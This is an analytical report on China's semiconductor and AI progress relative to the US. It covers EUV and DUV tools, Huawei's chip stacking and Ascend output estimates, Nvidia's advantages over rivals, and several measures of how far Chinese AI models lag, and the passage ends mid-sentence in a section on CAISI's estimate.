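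Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, built it with parts from old ASML machines bought second-hand. Huawei coordinates the project, which involves thousands of engineers across many companies and institutes. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but by December 2025 it had not made a working chip. Its builders were struggling most with the optics, which ASML buys from Carl Zeiss in Germany.

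China's government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, while people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. If China took as long as ASML did to get from a prototype to commercial chips, it would get there in about 2043. It should be faster, because it knows that the machine can work and has hired people who know how it works. But both dates are for working chips, and commercial production could take years longer. East Germany also had a working memory chip but could only make it in small quantities. The details of China's project come from anonymous sources, although Reuters had more than one for most of them.

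In July 2026, Potkin reported in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that a state-owned Shanghai company, Aishengna, had started making immersion DUV machines. These machines, the kind SMIC relies on, print finer patterns by putting a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. The company reportedly planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Its machines need more testing and are far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan analysts said that building a handful of machines is very different from building ones that stay accurate over thousands of wafers. The machines still matter because they would give SMIC an alternative if the West stopped selling or servicing the DUV machines it depends on. Potkin described the EUV prototype as still years from production.

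### Stacking instead of shrinking

Huawei says it has found a way around EUV. In May 2026 its chip chief, He Tingbo, announced "LogicFolding" and said it would let Huawei make 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031. TSMC plans to start making its own 1.4-nanometre chips in 2028, so if both companies kept to schedule, Huawei would be three years behind.

LogicFolding splits a circuit across two layers of silicon and bonds them face to face, so that twice as many transistors fit in the same area of the chip. The transistors themselves don't get smaller, so the name "1.4 nanometres" is misleading. Folding also lets some signals take a short route between layers instead of a long one across a single layer, which saves power and allows higher speeds. For its first phone chip to use the design, planned for autumn 2026, Huawei reports 54 per cent more transistors per square millimetre, 41 per cent less power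 and a 13 per cent higher top speed.

Huawei calculates transistor density by counting the transistors in every layer but the area of only one. Ahmad and Wagner apply the same method to its competitors' chips. Huawei's target for 2031 comes to 295 million transistors per square millimetre on their standard measure, while an AMD accelerator due in 2026, which also stacks two layers of logic, comes to 460 million. Stacking helps Huawei, but TSMC's customers can also stack layers, and theirs are denser.

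It is also unclear whether stacking will work for AI accelerators, which are much bigger and hotter than phone processors. In an example from Epoch, 70 per cent of phone-sized dies work. At the same defect density, only 12 per cent of 8 cm² dies would. A stack needs two good dies, so if the factory bonds them without testing them first, about half of the phone stacks would work but only about 1 per cent of the large ones. Some bonding machines can pick out dies that have already passed a test, which would help a lot, but each die holds only half a circuit, which is hard to test. A stack of accelerator dies would also be difficult to cool, because an accelerator draws hundreds of watts and the phone chip perhaps 10.

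Huawei has some advantages. China has a large packaging industry, and its memory maker YMTC already uses a similar bonding method. Export controls don't cover most of the bonding machines. Huawei also sells tens of millions of phones, which will give its factories a lot of practice before they try anything bigger. Huawei doesn't plan a folded Ascend until 2030.

### Memory and older chips

China has done much better in ordinary memory. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), its largest DRAM maker, had revenue of 118.71 billion yuan ($17.8 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, about seven times as much as a year earlier, according to the state-run newspaper Global Times. SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the same quarter.

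CXMT's chief executive attributed the increase to new capacity, busier factories, better yields and higher prices during a worldwide shortage. Higher prices must explain most of it, because the company was already running at about 250,000 wafers a month in September 2025 and can't have expanded sevenfold in a year. Market share is a better measure of how far CXMT has caught up. In 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that it would make just under 15 per cent of the world's DRAM in 2026, and put it only a couple of years behind the leaders in the current standard of computer memory. The teardown of Huawei's phones broadly supports this, as some contained CXMT memory about one generation behind the Samsung memory in others.

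Access to foreign tools and expertise explains part of the difference between CXMT and SMIC. DRAM of this kind doesn't need EUV. CXMT hired engineers from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and American and Japanese toolmakers taught it parts of the process. In September 2025 it was still not on the American trade blacklist. Buying from a new memory maker is also less risky than buying from a new foundry. The shortage is now giving CXMT a few years of high prices, which will help it pay for new factories, as the 1986 price agreement did for Korean companies.

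China has also expanded in mature nodes, the older processes used to make chips for cars, appliances and industrial machines. Its mature-node capacity grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025 and is now about half of the world total, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. DW's *China's chip ambitions shake up global tech industry* (2026) cites an estimate that China has about 30 per cent of the market for these chips. The gap between the two figures suggests that some factories are running well below capacity or selling their chips cheaply.

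### Did the controls hold China back or help it?

One reading is that the export controls stopped China's most advanced chipmaking from progressing. The CFR, an American foreign-policy institute, describes SMIC as stuck at 7 nanometres because it can't buy the machines to go further. McGuire (2025) told Congress that the controls had slowed China's progress but left too many gaps. The growing time lag supports both accounts, as does the contrast with CXMT, which had more foreign help and got closer to the frontier.

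SMIC's N+3 is roughly a fifth denser than the process before it, though, so "froze" is too strong. GlobalFoundries, UMC and Intel fell behind without any controls, and SMIC might have too. SMIC has gone further than UMC with worse equipment because its government was willing to pay.

The other reading is that the controls created a protected market that pays for China's learning. Before the controls, Huawei sent its best designs to TSMC, and SMIC had little chance of winning the work it now gets. Chinese customers provided 90.8 per cent of SMIC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). CSIS found that Chinese buyers were switching to domestic chips partly to hedge against new controls, but also because of government pressure and improvements in the chips.

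The effect may be greatest on toolmakers. A Chinese factory that could buy any ASML machine had no reason to buy a worse domestic one. Now Chinese toolmakers are getting demanding customers, which Soviet factories never had. Aishengna expects to deliver its first DUV machines to leading Chinese chipmakers, and JHICC, a blacklisted memory company, lets domestic toolmakers test their equipment on a working production line.

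So far the evidence for the first reading is stronger at the leading edge. Practice can raise SMIC's yields, but it can't make a DUV machine do what an EUV machine does. Sales alone won't pay for catching up either, since SMIC's 2025 revenue of $9.3 billion was less than a third of what TSMC spent on factories and equipment in 2024. The protected market would change the outcome at the frontier mainly by producing a usable EUV machine or by making stacking work on large chips, and neither is likely to be in volume production before 2030. Until then the controls probably hurt China more than they help it at the frontier, while in memory and older chips China is gaining ground anyway.

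## Why has no rival matched Nvidia?

SMIC's lack of EUV machines is one reason Huawei's AI accelerators are worse than Nvidia's. It can't be the only one, because American companies that can use the same foundry and buy the same memory as Nvidia have fallen far behind it too. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to late October 2026. AMD, its closest American competitor in accelerators, had data-centre revenue of $8.5 billion in a quarter that ended about a month earlier (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*).

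### More than a fast chip

Nvidia's accelerators are very large. Each one in the Blackwell generation, which arrived in late 2024, combines two dies with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Both dies are close to the largest size a lithography machine can print. In the next generation, Rubin, Nvidia moved the input and output circuits onto separate dies, which left more room for arithmetic on the main ones.

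Nvidia reserves the parts for these chips years ahead. By late October 2026 it had committed to buy $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports that the latest increase came mainly from multi-year deals for memory. AMD would need more than seven years of total revenue, at its third-quarter rate, to equal that $390 billion. Suppliers that expand to fill Nvidia's orders will serve Nvidia first. If demand collapsed, however, Nvidia would still owe money for parts it couldn't use.

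Developers train the largest models on tens of thousands of accelerators, which constantly exchange results, and a chip waiting for data does no useful work. Nvidia puts 72 accelerators in a rack and connects them so that each can send 900 gigabytes a second, even when all are sending at once. The speed drops to 100 gigabytes a second between racks, so Nvidia relies on software to keep the heaviest traffic inside each rack.

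That software builds on CUDA, the programming platform Nvidia introduced in 2007. CUDA includes ready-made code for the calculations AI needs, and the most popular tools for building models work well with it. A developer who switches to another company's chips has to adapt this code and relearn what makes it slow or crash. Software can matter more than a new generation of hardware. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same type of Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens (fragments of text) per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another.

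These advantages reinforce one another through Nvidia's customers. Frontier AI developers push the chips to their limits and discover what slows them down, for example when a model is split across many chips. Nvidia fixes what it can in software and designs its next chip to avoid the remaining problems. This gives developers a good reason to buy that chip, and their next models expose new problems. A competitor with few demanding customers learns less, even if its chips come from the same factory.

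As at TSMC, each generation of chips also helps pay for the next. In the third quarter Nvidia kept 74.8 per cent of its revenue after production costs. A rival with the same costs per chip could charge half as much and still make money on each one, so low costs do not protect Nvidia.

### AMD's better chips on paper

A good chip alone has not been enough to match Nvidia. AMD released its MI300X accelerator in 2023, a year after Nvidia's H100. It could do about 30 per cent more arithmetic per second and had at least twice the memory, according to figures in Blablová and Rahman (2025), *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. At release prices, it offered about four times as much arithmetic per dollar. AMD's newest accelerators use a more advanced TSMC process for some of their silicon than Nvidia's Rubin does.

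AMD was weaker than Nvidia in software and in connecting its chips. ROCm, its alternative to CUDA, was less mature, and Helios, its first complete AI rack, reached customers only in 2026. Those customers include Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, according to Infobae's *AMD prevé ingresos de 17.000 millones de dólares en el cuarto trimestre* (2026). Demanding users like these helped Nvidia improve, so AMD may now be starting its own feedback loop.

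AMD has not yet gained on Nvidia. Its data-centre revenue rose by 97 per cent in a year, but Nvidia's rose by 110 per cent, from about 11.8 times AMD's to 12.6 times. AMD's figure includes ordinary server processors, whose sales more than doubled, so the rest of its data-centre business, mainly accelerators, must have grown by less than 97 per cent.

The forecasts look better for AMD. It expects data-centre revenue to grow by about half in the fourth quarter. Nvidia's data-centre revenue would then be nine to ten times AMD's, if Nvidia meets its own forecast with a similar mix of sales. For 2027 AMD predicts total revenue will grow by more than 80 per cent, with data centres providing over 80 per cent of it. That implies its data-centre revenue would more than double, while Nvidia predicts 75 per cent growth in total revenue for its next financial year. At those rates AMD could narrow the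 gap, but closing it would take years.

### Intel's restarts and Google's own demand

Intel had more money than AMD but did worse. It bought the AI chip start-up Nervana in 2016 and another, Habana Labs, for about $2 billion in December 2019, and soon dropped Nervana's chips in favour of Habana's. Habana's Gaudi chips missed Intel's 2024 sales target of $500 million. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, blamed the switch between versions and software that was hard to use. In January 2025 Intel cancelled the commercial release of Falcon Shores, Gaudi's planned successor.

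Nvidia has kept CUDA going through every generation of its chips, so the code its customers have written remains useful. Intel's changes of direction gave developers little reason to learn its software. Intel did not plan to send its next data-centre accelerator, Crescent Island, to customers for testing until the second half of 2026.

Google succeeded by being its own first customer. It began work on its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) in 2013, after calculating that three minutes of voice search per user per day would double the computing its data centres had to do. It was using TPUs by 2015 but didn't rent them to other companies until 2018. Google also wrote the TPU's software and many of the models that ran on the chips, so it didn't have to persuade outside programmers to leave CUDA. Its services provided steady demand for the chips while it improved them.

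Google now trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs, and in October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of them. So a company can train frontier models without Nvidia's chips. Like the Japanese electronics groups, Google could rely on its own demand, but few companies need as many accelerators.

The other big cloud companies are designing accelerators too. In November 2026 an analyst asked whether Nvidia would accept lower profit margins to compete with its customers' own chips. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, largely avoided the question. Nvidia's sales to the largest cloud companies still grew by 71 per cent in a year, to $60.1 billion, though its sales to other data-centre customers grew by 195 per cent. In-house chips may explain part of that difference. Nvidia's financial support for its customers may explain another part, since it has guaranteed up to $118 billion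 of their obligations and other companies' debts.

### How much compute can Huawei make?

Huawei has to overcome both Nvidia's advantages and export controls. In 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much compute each company would produce in H100-equivalents (one unit is the rated performance of a single H100).

Epoch's median estimate is that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend accelerators and Nvidia will make 5.9 million accelerators. The average Ascend is equivalent to about 0.6 of an H100, and the average Nvidia chip to about 3.9. Huawei's total is therefore 0.88 million H100-equivalents, under 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. At the end of Epoch's range most favourable to Huawei, the figure would be 6 per cent.

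The scarcest part is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). To make it, a factory thins memory dies, stacks at least eight of them and connects the layers. Thousands of tiny wires then join the stack to the processor. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, are only beginning to produce HBM in quantity, and their HBM is about two generations behind the best.

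Huawei has responded by making two versions of its new accelerator. The Ascend 950PR uses slower memory and handles the first stage of answering a question, when the model reads the prompt and arithmetic speed matters most. The 950DT uses HBM for the second stage, when the model writes its answer and has to keep rereading data from memory. The table gives Epoch's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production, with a conversion based on each chip's rated speed.

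| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 0.38 million |
| Ascend 910C | HBM stockpile, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 0.33 million |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 0.12 million |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.04 million |

Huawei's older 910C chip is rated about 50 per cent faster than either version of its newer 950. TSMC made many of the 910C's dies for Huawei's front companies, but Huawei now depends much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire says the drop in speed may be a sign that Chinese factories struggle to make powerful accelerators in quantity.

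Epoch estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. This estimate leaves out Huawei's 950PR chip, whose slower memory probably also comes from China, so it may understate what China could make by itself. Including the 950PR would raise the 2026 figure to about 0.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 2 per cent of Nvidia's output.

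### From too little memory to slower chips

Epoch splits the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM into two parts:

output gap = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM

The first part compares how much working memory each company gets. The second compares how much arithmetic each company's chips do for every gigabyte.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
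|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute produced | About 200 times | About 100 times |

In this forecast, Huawei's memory supply improves quickly between 2026 and 2028 because CXMT and XMC build more capacity and raise their yields. Over the same period, Nvidia moves to chips that do far more arithmetic per gigabyte of memory. Memory is Huawei's main problem in 2026, but by 2028 the weakness of its chips matters almost as much.

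Huawei's time lag behind Nvidia barely changes. Its 950DT does about half the arithmetic of an H100, which began shipping in 2022, so Huawei is about four years behind. Epoch expects Huawei to release its first Ascend chip with roughly the peak performance of Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip from late 2024, in late 2028. It forecasts a lag of three to four years until at least 2030.

Huawei is staying roughly the same number of years behind Nvidia, even though the performance ratio between their best chips grows from about 7 in 2026 to 17.5 in 2027. If the lag is four years, a ratio of 7 means that the performance of Nvidia's best chip doubles about every 17 months, and a ratio of 17.5 means that it doubles about every 12. Because Nvidia is speeding up, the ratio grows even if Huawei keeps to its schedule.

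These ratios depend on the type of arithmetic, and they use a low-precision format in which Nvidia's newest chips are especially fast. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) puts the current gap at about fivefold when both chips use equivalent formats. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman put it at threefold and thought it was closing, but they compared older chips at higher precision.

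### What the forecast assumes

Epoch assumes that HBM supply, rather than SMIC's output or the packaging that joins memory to processors, will limit Huawei's production through 2028. If either of those is a tighter limit, Huawei will make even fewer chips than Epoch forecasts. Epoch also assumes that Huawei's chips will match the performance in its published plans.

Epoch uses estimates by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. In Epoch's projections, Huawei gets 75 per cent of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65 per cent in 2028 as other Chinese designers buy more. XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells it all to Huawei. Nvidia gets 52 per cent of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44 per cent in 2027 and 2028.

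Epoch treats the wafer figures as rates reached at the end of each year and assumes that turning a memory wafer into a finished accelerator takes five months. Together, these assumptions cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM by three quarters. Without them, the gap that year would be about 50-fold instead of 200-fold.

The 2028 figures depend heavily on Rubin Ultra, a future Nvidia chip. Epoch assumes it will have 256 gigabytes of memory, but reports have ranged from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. At a terabyte per chip, the same supply of memory would be enough for only about a quarter as many chips. But Epoch finds a gap of more than 20 times in every year from 2026 to 2028, even at the extremes of its uncertainty ranges.

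More high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would help Huawei but would not let it match Nvidia's output. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese suppliers, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would still be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, China's HBM capacity grows eighteenfold from the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That would be 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, two years earlier. Epoch calls this calculation rough, but it implies that Huawei's share could rise considerably by the end of the decade.

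In December 2025, McGuire estimated Huawei's output at 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, using assumptions he considered very generous to Huawei. He favours export controls and made the estimate while arguing against selling H200s to China. His estimate is only partly independent of Epoch's because they share some sources, including the two companies' own plans.

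Shipments are a better check on Epoch's figures. The market research company IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei accelerators in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. That is very close to Epoch's estimate of 800,000. IDC counted 572,000 in the first half of 2026, so Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half to reach Epoch's forecast of 1.5 million for the year. The forecast may therefore be somewhat high.

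### Where Huawei does better

Comparing chips by peak arithmetic speed exaggerates Huawei's disadvantage for some kinds of work. When a model writes an answer, its speed often depends on how fast the chip can read from memory. Nvidia's B300 has 8 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth and costs about $40,000. Huawei's 950DT has 4 terabytes a second, and Epoch assumes it will cost about $20,000, so the two may offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. This comparison is uncertain because nobody has an authoritative price for the 950DT.

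Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of three to five of Huawei's Ascend chips in inference (running a trained model) and eight to ten in frontier training. They also think the Ascend 950DT uses about as much energy per token as the GB300. These figures come mostly from their model of the hardware, not from direct tests. If these estimates are right, Huawei is much closer to Nvidia in serving users than in training the next frontier model.

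Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 accelerators, compared with 72 in Nvidia's rack, and the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in late 2026, is meant to link 8,192. In the larger system, distant chips communicate through several shared connections, which can become congested, so engineers have to arrange the work to keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. Google links up to 9,216 of its latest TPUs in a similar way, so the general approach can work. Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge its version. Better links also can't make up for a shortage of chips.

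Matching Nvidia requires good software. Huawei introduced CANN, its equivalent of CUDA, more than ten years after Nvidia introduced CUDA. Blablová and Rahman's sources heard developers complain about bugs, crashes and poor documentation. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

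Chinese developers now have a strong reason to improve CANN because they can't get enough Nvidia chips. As they move more work to Ascends, they will find faults that Huawei can fix in its software or its next chip. The same feedback loop helped Nvidia, though Huawei's is at an earlier stage. Huawei has published much of CANN's code so that outsiders can improve it, and its Ascend 950 chip supports CUDA's style of programming. Chinese laboratories may also be more willing than American ones to tell a chip supplier how their models work, since many of them publish their models anyway.

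Chinese chips show signs of progress in training large models. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators without reverting to an earlier saved version. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham find this plausible and estimate that the final run took about 33 days, probably on chips similar to Huawei's older 910B. Nobody outside the company can verify the claim, and Meituan hasn't said how efficiently it used the chips. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve their Nvidia chips for the most important training runs.

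### Winning a closed market

Huawei's share of the Chinese market is rising quickly, but analysts disagree about the pace. Nvidia still led in the first half of 2026, with 34 per cent of accelerators shipped in China to Huawei's 28 per cent, according to IDC figures reported by Baptista and Pan in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Bernstein, a brokerage firm, expected a much faster change, forecasting shares of about 8 per cent for Nvidia and about 50 per cent for Huawei for the whole of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia’s AI chip sales in China stall*.

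| | IDC, 2025 | IDC, first half of 2026 | Bernstein, 2025 | Bernstein's forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 55% | 34% | About 40% | About 8% |
| Huawei | About 20% | 28% | About 40% | About 50% |

If IDC's figures are right, Bernstein's forecast for Nvidia can't come true. IDC expects total shipments in China to grow by 19 per cent in 2026, to nearly 4.8 million chips. Nvidia shipped 678,000 in the first half, which would be about 14 per cent of the year's total even if it shipped nothing more. Bernstein and IDC may be counting different things, since they also disagreed about 2025. IDC didn't say which Nvidia products it had counted or whether it had included smuggled chips. Nvidia says it has earned nothing from H200 sales in China, so it is unclear what many of those 678,000 chips were.

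Huawei is gaining market share on either set of figures, but in a market where the US and Chinese governments both limit what customers can buy from Nvidia. Demand also exceeds supply, so Huawei can sell almost anything it makes. Its market share is therefore weak evidence of whether customers would prefer its chips if they could choose freely.

Huawei's share of units is also a poor measure of how much compute it supplies. Each of its 572,000 accelerators is equivalent to about 0.6 of an Nvidia H100, so together they equal around 340,000 H100s. Nvidia produces that much compute in less than a week at the rate Epoch estimates for 2026. A Chinese think tank cited by Global Times estimates that American companies supplied about 94 per cent of the world's AI chips in the first half of 2026 and Chinese companies 6 per cent, though China accounted for 20 to 30 per cent of demand.

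A protected market can still be a step towards the frontier. Japanese chipmakers started in one too, but by the time they led the world in memory, they were winning customers from American companies on quality. Huawei has not yet had to do that in AI accelerators, and will find it hard while its factories can't make enough chips for China.

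## Has anyone reached the AI frontier from behind?

Latecomers have found it much easier to catch up in AI models than in chips. Huawei's accelerators are about four years behind Nvidia's, but the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. Chinese developers can't freely buy the best chips, so it is useful to compare them with two latecomers that can: xAI, an American company with a great deal of money, and Mistral, a French one with much less.

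Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 scores about 126 on it and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI later found that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds to a little under a month of progress.

| Model | Date | Score | Leading rival's score at the time | Training compute (trillion trillion calculations) |
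|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.3 | 142.7 (OpenAI's o1) | 4 |
| xAI's Grok 3 | February 2025 | 138.7 | 142.7 (o1) | 350 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | 134.9 | 146.8 (OpenAI's o3) | Unknown |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147.4 | About 147 (o3) | 500 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 145.1 | 150.3 (GPT-5 Pro) | 4.2 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 157.7 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | No estimate |

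Some of these scores could be wrong by several points, and Epoch revises them slightly between editions. Epoch is confident in its estimate of DeepSeek's training compute but calls its estimate for Grok 4 speculative.

### Latecomers who could buy chips

xAI started in 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4, and drew level with OpenAI about two years later. Grok 4 scored about the same as o3, which was then three months old. OpenAI had also released a stronger version, o3-pro, so xAI reached the frontier without clearly taking the lead. It relied on enormous amounts of compute. OpenAI moved ahead again a month later with GPT-5, and if Epoch's speculative estimates are right, it used only about an eighth as much compute to train it.

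xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has stayed close. In September 2026 it was among four American companies whose new models ranked above the best Chinese one, according to the Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026).

Meta's record suggests that a rich company can also fall behind and recover. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025, scored lower than a model OpenAI had released seven months earlier. A year later, in a newer Epoch AI table, Meta's Muse Spark scored about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was then two months old.

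These cases count against the strong claim for companies, but much less for rival states, because xAI and Meta bought the same chips as the leaders and could hire from the same pool of researchers.

Mistral, also founded in 2023, has never held the top score. Its Medium 3 model of May 2025 scored below o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that was eight months old. Three weeks later, DeepSeek released an update of R1 that scored seven points higher than Medium 3. The comparison is a little unfair to Mistral, because Medium 3 may not have been its most ambitious model and its score has a wide margin of error. But DeepSeek had the better model even though Mistral could order any chip Nvidia sold. Like Europe's chipmakers before it, Mistral had access to the leaders' technology but not the money to use it on the same scale.

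### China's closest approaches

Chinese developers did much of their catching up in 2024. They first passed GPT-4's score in May of that year, 14 months after its release. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 came within about three points of OpenAI's o1, which was a month old. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) reports Stanford's AI Index finding that R1 briefly matched the best American system in February 2025. The gap then widened, and by mid-December 2025 no Chinese model had passed o3, which was eight months old.

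That winter, Justin Lin, head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Tang Jie of Z.ai warned that the gap might be growing. By June 2026 Tang was more confident. When Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model in early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long", according to the Hindustan Times.

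A month later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which had 2.8 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) rated it about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then less than three months old. K3 also came second, just behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, on a private test of office work that Moonshot couldn't have trained for. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the American lead might have collapsed. Ryan Fedasiuk of AEI published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

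K3's results were uneven, though. It led a ranking of how well models write the visible parts of websites, but The Decoder reports that it solved only about 39 per cent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test, while some American models solved close to 90 per cent. K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot itself had published, according to the blogger scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Another blogger, thezvi, noted in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch's index fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, so by that measure K3 was keeping pace with the American frontier without catching up.

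Chinese models had become more useful, however. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, but that K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

K3 fell from third in Artificial Analysis' ranking in July to ninth by September. Between releases, a follower's lag grows by a day every day, as long as the leaders keep improving. Most people write about the lag just after a big Chinese release, when it is smallest.

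### Seven ways to measure the gap

Estimates of how far behind China is differ partly because of timing, but also because they compare different things. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The UK's AI Security Institute studied China's leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Bloomberg Intelligence compared scores on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, as reported in The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a recent Epoch estimate and adds a forecast.

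| Estimate | Date or period | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to late 2025 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open and closed models | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Chinese open models and closed frontier models | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
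| Bloomberg Intelligence | October 2026 | Best Chinese and American scores on LiveBench | 3 per cent, down from 15 earlier in the year |
| Epoch AI, via Tom's Hardware | Autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware | Late November 2026 | Open and closed models, if curbs on distillation work | Up to 9 months |

To find the Chinese lag on a given day, Epoch takes the best Chinese score and looks for the last date on which the best American score was no higher. It treats scores within one point as equal. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 on 20 April 2026. The best American score had last been that low in mid-November 2025, just before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so by this method K2.6 was about five months behind.

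Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored almost eight points more than K2.6. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes nearly seven months to rise that far. Epoch's method still put K2.6 only five months behind, because the release didn't change which earlier American models K2.6 had matched. Progress comes in jumps, so the time since the leader was at the follower's level can differ from the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. Epoch's figures for open models show the same discrepancy, with an average lag of four months and an average gap of eight points.

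The lag of open models is also an imperfect measure of China's lag. The two are similar because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. But if an American company released a better open model, the lag of open models would shrink without China getting any closer to the frontier.

None of these estimates covers unreleased models. In June 2026 the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release its newest models, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). If American companies hold back strong models for longer than Chinese companies do, China's true lag is longer than the lag between released models.

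Bloomberg Intelligence's 3 per cent is the gap between two LiveBench scores, 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. It is a poor measure of relative ability because both scores are close to the maximum of 100. Lost points are more revealing, and DeepSeek's model lost about 14 per cent more of them than Anthropic's. Converting the gap into months would require knowing when an American model first scored 81.1. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese, which doesn't suggest near parity either.

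Percentages are even less useful for ratings based on people's preferences, because the zero point of such scales is arbitrary. K3's rating for website code was 1,679, about 3 per cent above Fable 5's 1,631, but adding 1,000 to every rating would shrink that percentage without changing how often people prefer each model's work. On the usual scale, a 48-point lead means people would prefer K3's work about 57 times in 100.

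Scores can also shift because the test has changed. In August, GLM-5.3 scored 60 on Artificial Analysis' index and Claude Opus 5 scored 63, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By late November, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. American models had improved, but Artificial Analysis had also added tests on which Chinese models do worse, so the increase in the gap from 3 points to 18 may be partly due to the new tests.

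### Is CAISI's estimate fair?

CAISI's estimate carries official weight, and its method is unusually well documented. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and

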